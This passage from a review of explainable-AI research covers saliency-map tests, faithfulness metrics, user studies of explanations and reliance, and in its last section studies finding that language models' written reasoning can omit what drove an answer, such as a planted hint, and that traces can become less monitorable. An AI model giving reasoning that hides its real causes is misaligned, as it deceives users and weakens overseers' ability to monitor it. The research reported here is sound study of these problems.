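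With integrated gradients, the sign of each pixel's score, which shows whether the pixel counts for or against the class, became meaningless almost as soon as the randomising began. But the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible, so a person looking at the map could easily have thought that nothing had changed.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted believable parts of handwritten digits. The researchers also ran an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model, and its output looked strikingly like some of the heat maps. Such maps may be convincing because people expect a good explanation to highlight the object's outline.

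*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that whether a method passes these checks depends on the task. In its tests on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and produced maps that differed visibly from those for a random network. A failed check therefore counts against a method on one type of image, but perhaps not on others. Passing is also limited evidence, because it shows that the map depends on the model in some way, not that the map is accurate.

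### Tests that remove features

A more direct test is to delete whatever an explanation marks as important and see how far the model's score falls. But an image with a blacked-out region is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Hooker and colleagues avoided this problem by retraining the model on the altered images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, reports that Hooker and colleagues found several methods ranked pixels little better than chance. Later work showed that filling every deleted region with the same fixed value can distort the results, so the test itself may have caused some of the methods' poor scores.

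Different tests can also rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a filter gives an email a spam score of 0.9. The word "prize" alone would score 0.8, and the email without "prize" would still score 0.8 because it also contains "winner". The word "click" alone would score 0.3, and the email without it would score 0.5. An explanation that highlights "prize" would therefore do better on a test that keeps only the highlighted word, while one that highlights "click" would do better on a test that removes it.

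| | "prize" | "click" |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: drop when only this word remains (lower is better) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Comprehensiveness: drop when this word is deleted (higher is better) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Sufficiency ranks "prize" as the more faithful explanation of the score, while comprehensiveness ranks "click" higher. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that these two measures and a third, which checks whether feature scores predict the effect of altering the input, can each reverse the others' ranking of a pair of explanations. The paper argues that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, and that anyone who applies a test must justify the test by what the explanation is for.

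Shanklin and colleagues examine the notice that American lenders must send to applicants they refuse, listing the "principal reasons". One bank has proposed choosing the reasons with a variant of Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues find that the purpose of the notice supports some of the choices in the bank's procedure but does not settle others. These choices may affect whether the notice mentions an applicant's debt.

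Some tests are too easy to pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists one that checks whether the feature scores add up to the change in the model's output, and notes that some methods pass simply because they are designed to produce scores that do. The loan explanation, which gives debt a score of zero, would pass this test.

Results from 2026 also suggest that a method can work for one type of model and fail for another. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) audits heat maps from medical vision-language models, which take in an image and produce text. It compares the maps with boxes around the abnormality and with outlines drawn by radiologists, then covers 256 patches of each image in turn to see whether the highlighted ones affect the output. Every vision-language model failed at least one of the three tests, while ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed them all. Only the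 patch test measures faithfulness directly, because if a model relied on a label in the corner of the X-ray, an accurate map would highlight the label and fail both comparisons with the radiologists' judgement. Even so, a hospital choosing software shouldn't assume that heat maps validated on a classifier will be as reliable on a newer system that writes reports.

### When explanation methods disagree

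For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

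Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and several based on gradients, on four datasets. The extent of disagreement varied enormously:

- For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position for fewer than 10 per cent of the top 11 words.
- For photographs divided into patches, LIME and SHAP ranked the patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90.
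- For single pixels in photographs, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001, which is no agreement at all.

Two methods can disagree even when both are faithful to the model. Suppose a model computes 3*a* + *b*, where *a* is 1 and *b* is 10. The gradient ranks *a* first, because a small change in *a* has three times the effect of the same change in *b*. Multiplying each gradient by the input ranks *b* first, because *b* contributes 10 to the total and *a* only 3. Krishna and colleagues found persistent disagreement between these two methods. Disagreement is therefore weaker evidence of error than it looks, but it is a serious problem for anyone who sees a chart headed "most important features" without knowing which kind of importance it shows.

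When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, 86 per cent of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said the practitioner didn't know what to do. Practitioners chose SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. A company that wants its model to look fair could run several explanation methods and publish the most flattering result.

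### Models that need no second algorithm

These problems arise because the explanation and the model are different things. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, summarise the objection of the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who opposes explaining opaque models after the fact in high-stakes work because the explanation may misrepresent the model. The alternative is a model that people can read directly, such as a short points system or a generalised additive model (GAM). A GAM adds up separate contributions:

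score = constant + *f*₁(income) + *f*₂(debt) + …

Each *f* can be any curve, and a designer can plot it because it depends on only one feature. The plots show the model itself, so they are necessarily faithful to it.

Readable models can match the accuracy of more complex ones, despite the usual objection that they are less accurate. On the census data that Kaur and colleagues used, a GAM scored 0.907 and a more complex model 0.904. But a plain GAM can't represent every pattern. In the loan example, debt raised the score when income was known and lowered it when income was not. If the two features are independent, no sum of separate curves can do that. If the effect of debt depends on income, the designer has to add a term for the pair, and each such term makes the model harder to read. The approach hardly applies to images, since a curve for every pixel would not help a radiologist. Some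 image models instead predict named concepts first and base the diagnosis on those, so users can also correct the concepts.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to language models and sets two conditions that designers can train a model to meet. The explanation's scores must predict what happens when someone alters the parts it refers to, and the model's training must have included alterations of that kind. By this standard, LIME's greyed-out patches and SHAP's impossible loan applicants are poor tests of most existing models.

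### How data scientists read the displays

A chart that matches the model can still mislead people who misread it. Kaur and colleagues gave 11 data scientists census data, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and either GAM plots or SHAP charts. They had planted errors in the data, such as changing the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Careless handling of missing values might cause the same error.

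Only 4 of the 11 raised any doubt about the jump. One participant with a GAM wrote: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The plot accurately showed that the model had learned to predict higher earnings for 38-year-olds, but this pattern came from a fault in the data, and the participant took it to be true of people. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

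A larger survey, of 197 people with machine-learning experience, found the same. When asked what the score axis meant in a chart explaining one prediction, 5.6 per cent described it accurately and 54.6 per cent did not understand it at all. Many thought it showed the model's prediction. People given GAM plots read them more accurately than people given SHAP charts read theirs, and found the work less demanding, but the two groups were also working with different models.

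Kaur and colleagues showed some participants charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared at the top. These participants had less confidence in the model, which suggests that they were paying some attention, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. More experienced participants gave lower ratings. The study used a single session with unfamiliar data, and people may do better with a system they know well. But the participants were specialists and had a tutorial, and a loan officer or a nurse would usually have neither that expertise nor a tutorial.

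### Displays of a language model's internals

The methods above explain an output by its input. Researchers have also begun to display the steps inside a language model. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced attribution graphs, which diagram these steps for a single response. Each graph starts with the words of the prompt and ends with candidates for the next word. Between them are features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers try to label with a meaning. Lines show how strongly each feature affected the next.

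To draw the graph, the researchers first train a more readable component to imitate parts of the original network. They then trace the steps in this "replacement model". As with LIME, the user sees an explanation of a stand-in for the original model. "Error nodes" in the graph represent the part of the calculation that the stand-in fails to reproduce. A researcher can check a suspected step by changing a feature and seeing whether the output changes as expected from the graph. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps a model took.

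Later work has filled some of the gaps. Language models also have attention layers, which move information between words. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added an account of why attention goes where it does. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that traces attention in a single run of the original model rather than in a stand-in.

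Older explanation methods don't transfer easily to these features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores for 116 internal features with the effect of altering each one. The scores correlated with the size of the effect at about 0.26 to 0.28, but had no reliable correlation with its direction. A bar chart of these scores would give users a rough idea of which features mattered, but they couldn't trust it to show the direction of each feature's effect.

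Anyone with some programming skill can now make attribution graphs for certain models. Anthropic released the software for models whose weights are public, and the website Neuronpedia hosts a version that runs in a browser. Neuronpedia also reports replications by researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind. According to the software's PyPI page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the model must come with pre-trained transcoders, which are readable components that imitate parts of the network. In practice, these requirements limit the graphs to researchers and enthusiasts. A patient who asks a commercial chatbot about a medicine can't make a graph for its answer, because she doesn't have the model's weights or transcoders for it.

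## Whether explanations of predictions improve decisions

An explanation that accurately reflects how a model works helps people catch errors only if it looks different when the prediction is wrong. Researchers can test this by giving two groups the same cases and predictions, and showing explanations to only one group. If the explanations expose errors, that group should reject more of the wrong predictions without rejecting more of the right ones.

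### Spotting a model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with about 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model simple enough to print on the screen. The shortest version started from a fixed figure and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

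For the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight features of the apartment, with weights visible or hidden, and the fifth had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two models' rounded predictions were identical for nearly all of them. When the weights were visible, the explanation was faithful by definition, because it was the model itself.

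Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the real price of each. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The researchers deliberately ended with two apartments that the model overpriced. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other, which they had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's predictions were too high because it took no account of how many bathrooms a one-bedroom apartment can use.

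People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, so they had learned from the display how it worked. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with hidden weights, even though the model was more accurate than they were. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not. On the two-bathroom apartment, the groups departed from the model by similar amounts, but those who saw the weights made less accurate estimates, and people with no model were more accurate than any group with a model. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave similar results.

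Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why seeing the model's weights made people worse at correcting its mistakes. A screen full of numbers may have distracted them from the apartment's odd layout. People who understood the model may also have been swayed by its inflated price, because they had just guessed it correctly and still had it in front of them when they gave their own estimate. In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they heard about the model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes.

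The fourth experiment, with 800 people, didn't ask participants to guess the model's prediction. Visible weights again kept people closer to the inflated prices, so the earlier guess can't have been the whole cause. Half the participants also saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved their estimates, and among those who saw it, visible weights made no significant difference. This fits the idea that the numbers had distracted people, although the warning also identified the unusual feature for them.

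The model's weights contained the information needed to predict the error. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had used the large weight on bathrooms to design test cases that the model would misprice. But they were looking for failures and had plenty of time, whereas the participants were trying to price an apartment and move on to the next.

Clinicians had similar trouble in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023, in the medical journal *JAMA*), a randomised experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They were given descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each clinician diagnosed two patients unaided, then three with an ordinary AI model and three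 with a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to find pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps on the X-rays.

| | Change from unaided accuracy (73.0%), in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no heat map | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no heat map | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

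The heat maps for the biased models highlighted parts of the X-ray with little bearing on the diagnosis, which gave an alert clinician a reason to doubt the finding. Showing the heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost when they used a biased model. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this recovery ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the result is consistent with no benefit or a fairly useful one. Even with a recovery of 7.2 points, clinicians would have done better without the biased model.

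### Accepting right and wrong predictions alike

An explanation may also persuade people that the prediction is right. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) looked for this effect on tasks where people and the AI were about equally good, so each had a chance to correct the other. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online, some of whom did not pass the screening. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the test questions. In earlier trials, unaided people had scored 87 per cent on the beer reviews, 85 per cent on the book reviews and 67 per cent on the test.

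Each condition had about 100 participants. Some worked alone. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, a percentage meant to show how likely the answer was to be right, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that contributed most to the prediction. In some conditions the display also highlighted words that favoured the opposite answer.

On beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone and 89 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. The AI alone scored 84 per cent. When people also saw highlights for the predicted answer, they scored 88 per cent. Explanations did not significantly improve scores in any of the three tasks.

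This average combines gains and losses. On beer reviews and test questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as one would expect if explanations had simply made people more likely to accept its answers. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people could see the AI's mistakes on books without help, and may have learned to ignore it.

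The results on the test questions are weak evidence about computed explanations, because no algorithm could produce reasonable ones for these questions. One of the researchers wrote the explanations instead, condensing a preparation book's explanation of each correct answer and arguing for each wrong answer in the same style. Participants therefore read a competent argument for the AI's answer whether or not the answer was right. The result shows that persuasive text can mislead people, but it shows little about whether an accurate account of the model would. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis traced most of the loss on this task to following the AI in the wrong cases.

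A later experiment, *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), tried to identify users' thought processes. In it, 200 people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's and then gave a final one. For 102 participants, the AI's answer came with a short SHAP chart. The model was 98 per cent accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was right about only half the cars in the experiment. Participants never learned whether their answers were right.

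On average, participants corrected 0.6 of their wrong answers after good advice and abandoned 1.0 of their right answers after bad advice, so the AI's advice left them with slightly fewer right answers overall. Seeing explanations correlated only weakly with corrections (0.04) and with abandoned right answers (0.11), and in a sample of 200, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

The opposing effects that Matschak and colleagues report appear in the participants' answers to a questionnaire. People with explanations rated the AI as somewhat more transparent. People who found it more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both of these attitudes went with abandoning more right answers. After allowing for the two attitudes, people who found the AI transparent abandoned fewer. In standardised units, the estimates combine as follows:

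−0.26 (direct) + 0.21 (through trust) + 0.22 (through responsibility) = 0.17

Overall, a feeling of transparency was therefore associated with slightly more harmful switching and, to the same extent (0.17), more helpful switching. This again looks like a general readiness to accept the AI's advice.

The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but could not randomly assign how transparent participants found the system. A participant who already liked AI might have rated the system as transparent, competent and responsible, and also followed it more often. The analysis can't rule this out, so its account of how explanations could have opposing effects is only plausible. The explanations themselves had almost no effect.

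### Confidence scores

A confidence score contains no reasoning, but it can help users decide which predictions to doubt. Bansal and colleagues split each set of 50 reviews in their tasks at the AI's median confidence, about 89 per cent. The AI was wrong about 7 of the 25 reviews below that level (28 per cent) and 1 of the 25 above it (4 per cent). An explanation would be worth adding only if it helped users tell right predictions from wrong ones within those two groups.

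The researchers tried to build on this with "adaptive" explanations, which highlighted only the words supporting the AI's answer when its confidence was high, and words supporting either answer when it was low. People did agree with the AI less often on the low-confidence reviews, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, because they still had to work out the right answer themselves. The AI also made one mistake with high confidence, and the explanation for it highlighted only the words supporting the wrong answer.

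When Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI, 22 per cent mentioned its confidence, and some described a rule such as accepting anything above 85 per cent. Only about 5 per cent of those shown explanations said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an earlier experiment in which people predicted from census data whether a person's income was above $50,000. Confidence scores led participants to follow the AI more when it was likely to be right and less when it was likely to be wrong. A chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction did not have this effect. However, even the confidence scores did not raise accuracy significantly. To improve on a prediction they doubted, participants needed knowledge that the model lacked, and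 they probably had little of it.

Confidence scores can also mislead, because a model can give a wrong answer a high score. The review classifier's raw scores were unreliable, so Bansal and colleagues had to use separate data to adjust them to roughly match how often it was right. On unfamiliar cases, such as X-rays from a different hospital's scanner, a model may still give high scores but be right less often than they indicate.

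*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) compared people's confidence in their decisions when they worked unaided, with an AI's predictions, or with predictions and explanations in the form of rules. People who had only the predictions were slightly more confident than unaided people, and there was no evidence that explanations raised confidence further. Individuals also tended to be more accurate on the decisions they felt surer about, with a correlation of 0.48. An interface could therefore highlight cases where the user's confidence is low and the system's is high, or the reverse.

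### The average effect

Each experiment uses particular tasks and systems, so researchers have combined results from several. Haag pooled 33 studies, drawn from 27 articles, that measured how often people chose correctly between fixed options. He expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores typically vary within a group.

| Comparison | Participants | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
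|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Most of the gain therefore came from the predictions. In Bansal and colleagues' beer task, the scores of people with AI help had a standard deviation of 5 or 6 percentage points. A difference of 0.09 standard deviations would be about half a percentage point, or one extra correct answer for every four people who each read 50 reviews.

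The true effect may be smaller still. Haag graded each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or selective reporting. Explanations appeared to add 0.28 standard deviations in studies at high risk of bias, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns, and 0.05 in those at low risk. The interval for the low-risk studies runs from −0.04 to 0.14, which is compatible with no effect and with the overall estimate of 0.09, but not with a large benefit.

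Feature-based explanations added 0.11 standard deviations and example-based explanations added 0.07, while counterfactuals subtracted 0.02. These differences could easily be due to chance. On this evidence, designers have no good reason to expect better decisions from replacing a bar chart of features with a set of similar cases.

An average near zero could still include large benefits in some settings and large harms in others. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) combined results from only nine articles in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They found that explanations improved decisions by 0.07 standard deviations over AI advice alone, with an interval of −0.15 to 0.30. They calculated that the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. Effects varied less in Haag's larger collection. When he removed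 five unusual results, the average barely changed, at 0.10, and chance could explain most of the remaining variation.

The two analyses also treat confidence scores differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as a kind of explanation, whereas some of the systems in Haag's "AI alone" group displayed one. Their results are therefore not perfectly comparable, but neither analysis found that explanations added much. Compared with no help, AI with explanations produced similar gains in both, 0.59 in the smaller analysis and 0.52 in the larger.

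The small positive average may not mean that explanations help people catch errors. Explanations could simply make people more willing to accept the AI's answers, which would also raise accuracy when the AI is usually right. Haag could not test whether the benefit depended on the AI's accuracy, partly because many of the studies did not report it. His average also combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, and Bansal and colleagues found that explanations had opposite effects in these two cases.

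### Why a gain and a loss can both be true

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reports an apparently contrary result. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The meta-analysis covered 370 measured effects from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Berger and colleagues later re-examined it.

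Haag's 0.52 measures the pair against a person working alone, while Vaccaro and colleagues compare the pair with the better of the person and the AI, which was often the AI. The same experiment can produce both results. Bansal and colleagues collected earlier studies of explanations that reported scores for the person, the AI and the pair, including the one by Zhang and colleagues on incomes.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Against person alone | Against the better of the two |
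|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% | +23.5 | −12.4 |
| Predicting income | 65% | 75% | 73% | +8 | −2 |
| Judging nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% | +28 | −1 |

In every row, people did better with the AI than alone, but worse than the AI alone. An article could correctly report that the AI improved people's accuracy on the hotel reviews by more than 23 points without mentioning that the AI alone made about half as many mistakes as the two together. In their own experiments, Bansal and colleagues avoided this gap by choosing cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, and the pairs did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found more generally that combinations tended to do better than both the person and the AI when the person was more accurate, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

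Neither baseline isolates the effect of explanations, which requires a comparison with people who have the same AI without explanations, as in Haag's estimate of 0.09. Vaccaro and colleagues tested whether explanations reduced the shortfall of human-AI combinations relative to the better of the human or AI alone, and found no significant difference. Their comparison is less direct than random assignment within one experiment because it draws on many different tasks and systems, but it agrees with Haag's result.

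The relevant baseline depends on the decision. Haag's 0.52 is encouraging for a hospital that must leave diagnosis to doctors and wants to know whether an AI will help them. If the hospital has already bought the AI and is deciding whether to pay extra for heat maps, the figure to use is 0.09. Vaccaro and colleagues' result matters most to an organisation that could let the AI decide alone, such as a website filtering fake reviews.

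### Expertise, realistic work and better explanations

Defenders of explanations can reasonably object that most of these experiments tested the wrong people. Someone paid a few dollars to judge beer reviews may not recognise a bad reason, but a radiologist would know at once that a heat map highlighting the collarbone is not evidence of pneumonia. Bansal and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to experts in high-stakes work.

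But the available studies of experts are not much more encouraging. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had the relevant training and still followed the biased models. A 2026 review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first unaided, then with an AI's prediction, and then with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the prediction, and to 88.5 per cent with the heat map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons also went through the three stages in order, so practice alone might have raised the final score.

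Some medical studies report a benefit. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports the improvement described in its title, but to keep the study short, the researchers included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Participants could therefore improve just by agreeing with the AI more often, and the experiment could not show whether the same explanations would have led them to accept wrong advice. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and recommend further work on how different AI errors affect users.

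Expertise may still help in ways these experiments were too small or too short to reveal. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants. They concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but are often not enough to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Explanations that were very technical, demanding or even too simple could reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. If that is right, experienced users should be less vulnerable, and the inexperienced users whom designers most want to protect would be at greatest risk.

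The review is less useful for estimating how often explanations cause harm, because Romeo and Conti selected studies that were already about automation bias or over-reliance. They also excluded conference papers, where much of the research on explanations appears, including the experiments by Bansal and Zhang. They distinguish errors of commission, such as a nurse giving a drug because the system wrongly recommended it, from errors of omission, such as a nurse missing a dangerous interaction because no alert appeared. Experiments in which the AI offers an answer for every case reveal only errors of commission. An explanation attached to a recommendation could hardly prevent an error of omission, since the system would have made no recommendation to explain.

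Another common complaint is that the tasks in these experiments are artificial. Participants in the car-price experiment had no personal stake in the answers and never found out which ones were right. A doctor who may have to defend a diagnosis has more reason to read the explanation carefully, and sees enough cases to learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. Bansal and colleagues' participants did learn the correct answer after every case. Those judging reviews earned money for each correct decision and a bonus if their accuracy exceeded 90 per cent, which they could not achieve by copying an AI that was right 84 per cent of the time. Explanations still did not help them. This answers part of the complaint, but thirteen minutes of judging beer reviews is too little to show how explanations would affect a doctor's decisions over a year of practice.

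Explanations might also be less effective in realistic conditions. Participants in an experiment have agreed to spend the session on the task, whereas a doctor at the end of a shift may notice that a prediction comes with a heat map but not examine it.

The explanations may have failed to help because they were poor. Bansal and colleagues tested this on the reviews by replacing LIME's highlights with the phrases that one of the researchers found most convincing for each side. On beer reviews, 53 per cent of participants rated the hand-picked explanations as useful, compared with 38 per cent for the computed ones. Accuracy did not improve significantly, so making explanations clearer and more appealing was not enough. Phrases that exposed the model's weakness might have worked better than convincing ones. Bansal and colleagues argue that explanations should inform users, but that many algorithms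 instead produce the most persuasive case for the model's answer.

Haag thinks the fit between explanation and task may matter more than the type of explanation. Someone who has to classify an image quickly may benefit from seeing which region influenced the result, but have no use for a list of changes that would have reversed it. Someone exploring how a system behaves may find that list the most helpful. This could explain why no type of explanation did best across the 27 articles he examined. It is still a hypothesis, because he compared types of explanation but did not measure how well each suited its task.

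The best examples of explanations exposing errors come from people examining a whole model. Bansal and colleagues mention a readable model for hospital patients that had learned to treat a history of asthma as lowering the risk of dying from pneumonia. Medical experts became suspicious when they saw this in the model's plots. The plots were informative because they showed a general rule that doctors could compare with what they already knew. A heat map or bar chart for one patient rarely shows such a rule, and the doctor reading it has to judge the patient as well as the model.

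Explanations might also save time without improving accuracy. Of the participants who said they used the highlights in the review tasks, 27 per cent used them to read faster on beer reviews and 32 per cent on book reviews. Haag's analysis counted only correct decisions, so it would not measure any time saved. A reader who skips to the highlighted words may finish sooner with the same score, but is less likely to notice a sentence that the model overlooked.

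## Written reasoning from language models and its effect on users

A radiologist looking at a heat map has to work out what a highlighted patch means, whereas a language model can give its reasons in sentences, which almost anyone can read. Computed explanations such as heat maps have done little to improve people's decisions. Written reasoning might do more, because it sets out an argument in which a reader may notice a mistake.

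### Traces, summaries and after-the-fact explanations

Researchers first obtained reasoning traces, often called chains of thought, by asking models to think step by step before answering. Companies now build reasoning models, which write a trace by default because this improves their answers. A reasoning summary is a shortened version of the trace.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) prints a trace, a summary and an after-the-fact explanation for a calculus problem that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 solved correctly. The trace contains a shortcut, doubts about whether it is always valid, a second derivation of it, the worked integral and, at the end, a discussion of how to format the answer. The summary is a few lines long and replaces the main calculation with "After performing the necessary calculations". A second model,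 instructed to explain why the answer was correct, wrote the after-the-fact explanation, which is a tidy proof without any doubts. A student could check the trace or the proof line by line, but not the summary, because it omits the main calculation.

According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries of reasoning traces, while DeepSeek R1 provides the trace itself. Ordinary chatbot replies also often contain after-the-fact explanations. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that ChatGPT generally stated its answer first and then gave supporting details. Users may not be able to tell from the screen whether they are reading a trace, a summary or an after-the-fact explanation.

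### Whether a trace matches the computation

A trace has some connection to the answer, because the model calculates each new word from all the words before it, including its own. But the trace may omit things that influenced the answer. For example, if a prompt hints that the answer to a chemistry question is B, the model may choose B because of the hint and still write a chemistry argument for B that never mentions the hint.

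Early tests found mismatches between models' written reasoning and how they reached their answers. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could use a chain of thought to justify answers they had derived from superficial cues in the prompt. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues altered the chain, for example by cutting it short or inserting mistakes, and found that models could still reach the correct answer. This suggests that the answers did not depend entirely on the written steps, though a model might also have corrected an inserted mistake without saying so.

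Reasoning models seem to describe their reasoning more faithfully than other models do. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested three of them, including DeepSeek R1, and found them substantially more faithful than models without this training. The test used only one kind of hint, which invited the model to agree with the user. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used no planted hints and instead looked for inconsistencies on standard test questions, such as a model defending the same answer to two questions that logically require different ones. It also found reasoning models more faithful, but not entirely so. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion.

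These tests compare what a model writes under different conditions and don't observe the calculation directly, so they can show that a trace left something out but not that it is complete. *Lie to Me* also separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well an observer can follow what a model is doing by reading its trace. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if its trace omits an important factor. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable.

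Users are unlikely to notice an unfaithful explanation by reading it. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw a single explanation rated unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as faithful ones. How much faithfulness matters depends on what the user is trying to judge. If a model gives a valid proof, the theorem is true however the model arrived at it. This is an advantage of written reasoning over a heat map, which can't be valid independently of the model. But if a model rejects a job applicant because of her name and cites her lack of experience, the manager needs to know the real cause, and a plausible argument will mislead him.

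### When the user knows something the AI does not

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning helps people decide when to overrule it. In the experiment, 752 people recruited online acted as hiring managers. The 20 candidates in the first half had scores from 1 to 5 for education and experience. The 20 in the second half also had a score for personality fit, which represented what an interviewer might learn by meeting them.

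A formula that weighted education at 1, experience at 1.2 and personality at 1.5 generated the correct decisions. Participants had to infer the pattern from ten past decisions. The AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the same ten decisions but never the personality scores, and participants were told this. The researchers had chosen the weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people in the first half and less accurate in the second.

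For each candidate, participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision and received no feedback during the task. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no reasoning, one paragraph of it or three. Those who saw no reasoning watched a spinner labelled "AI is thinking" for as long as the one-paragraph version took to appear, so that a difference in waiting time could not explain the result.

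| | No reasoning | One paragraph | Three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, personality score added | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in final accuracy from the personality score, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Participants in every group overruled the AI more often when they had information it lacked. But those who saw reasoning overruled it less often than those who saw none, and agreed with it about 4 percentage points more often. One paragraph of reasoning had almost the same effect as three. Chen and colleagues describe this effect as increased trust, though they measured reliance.

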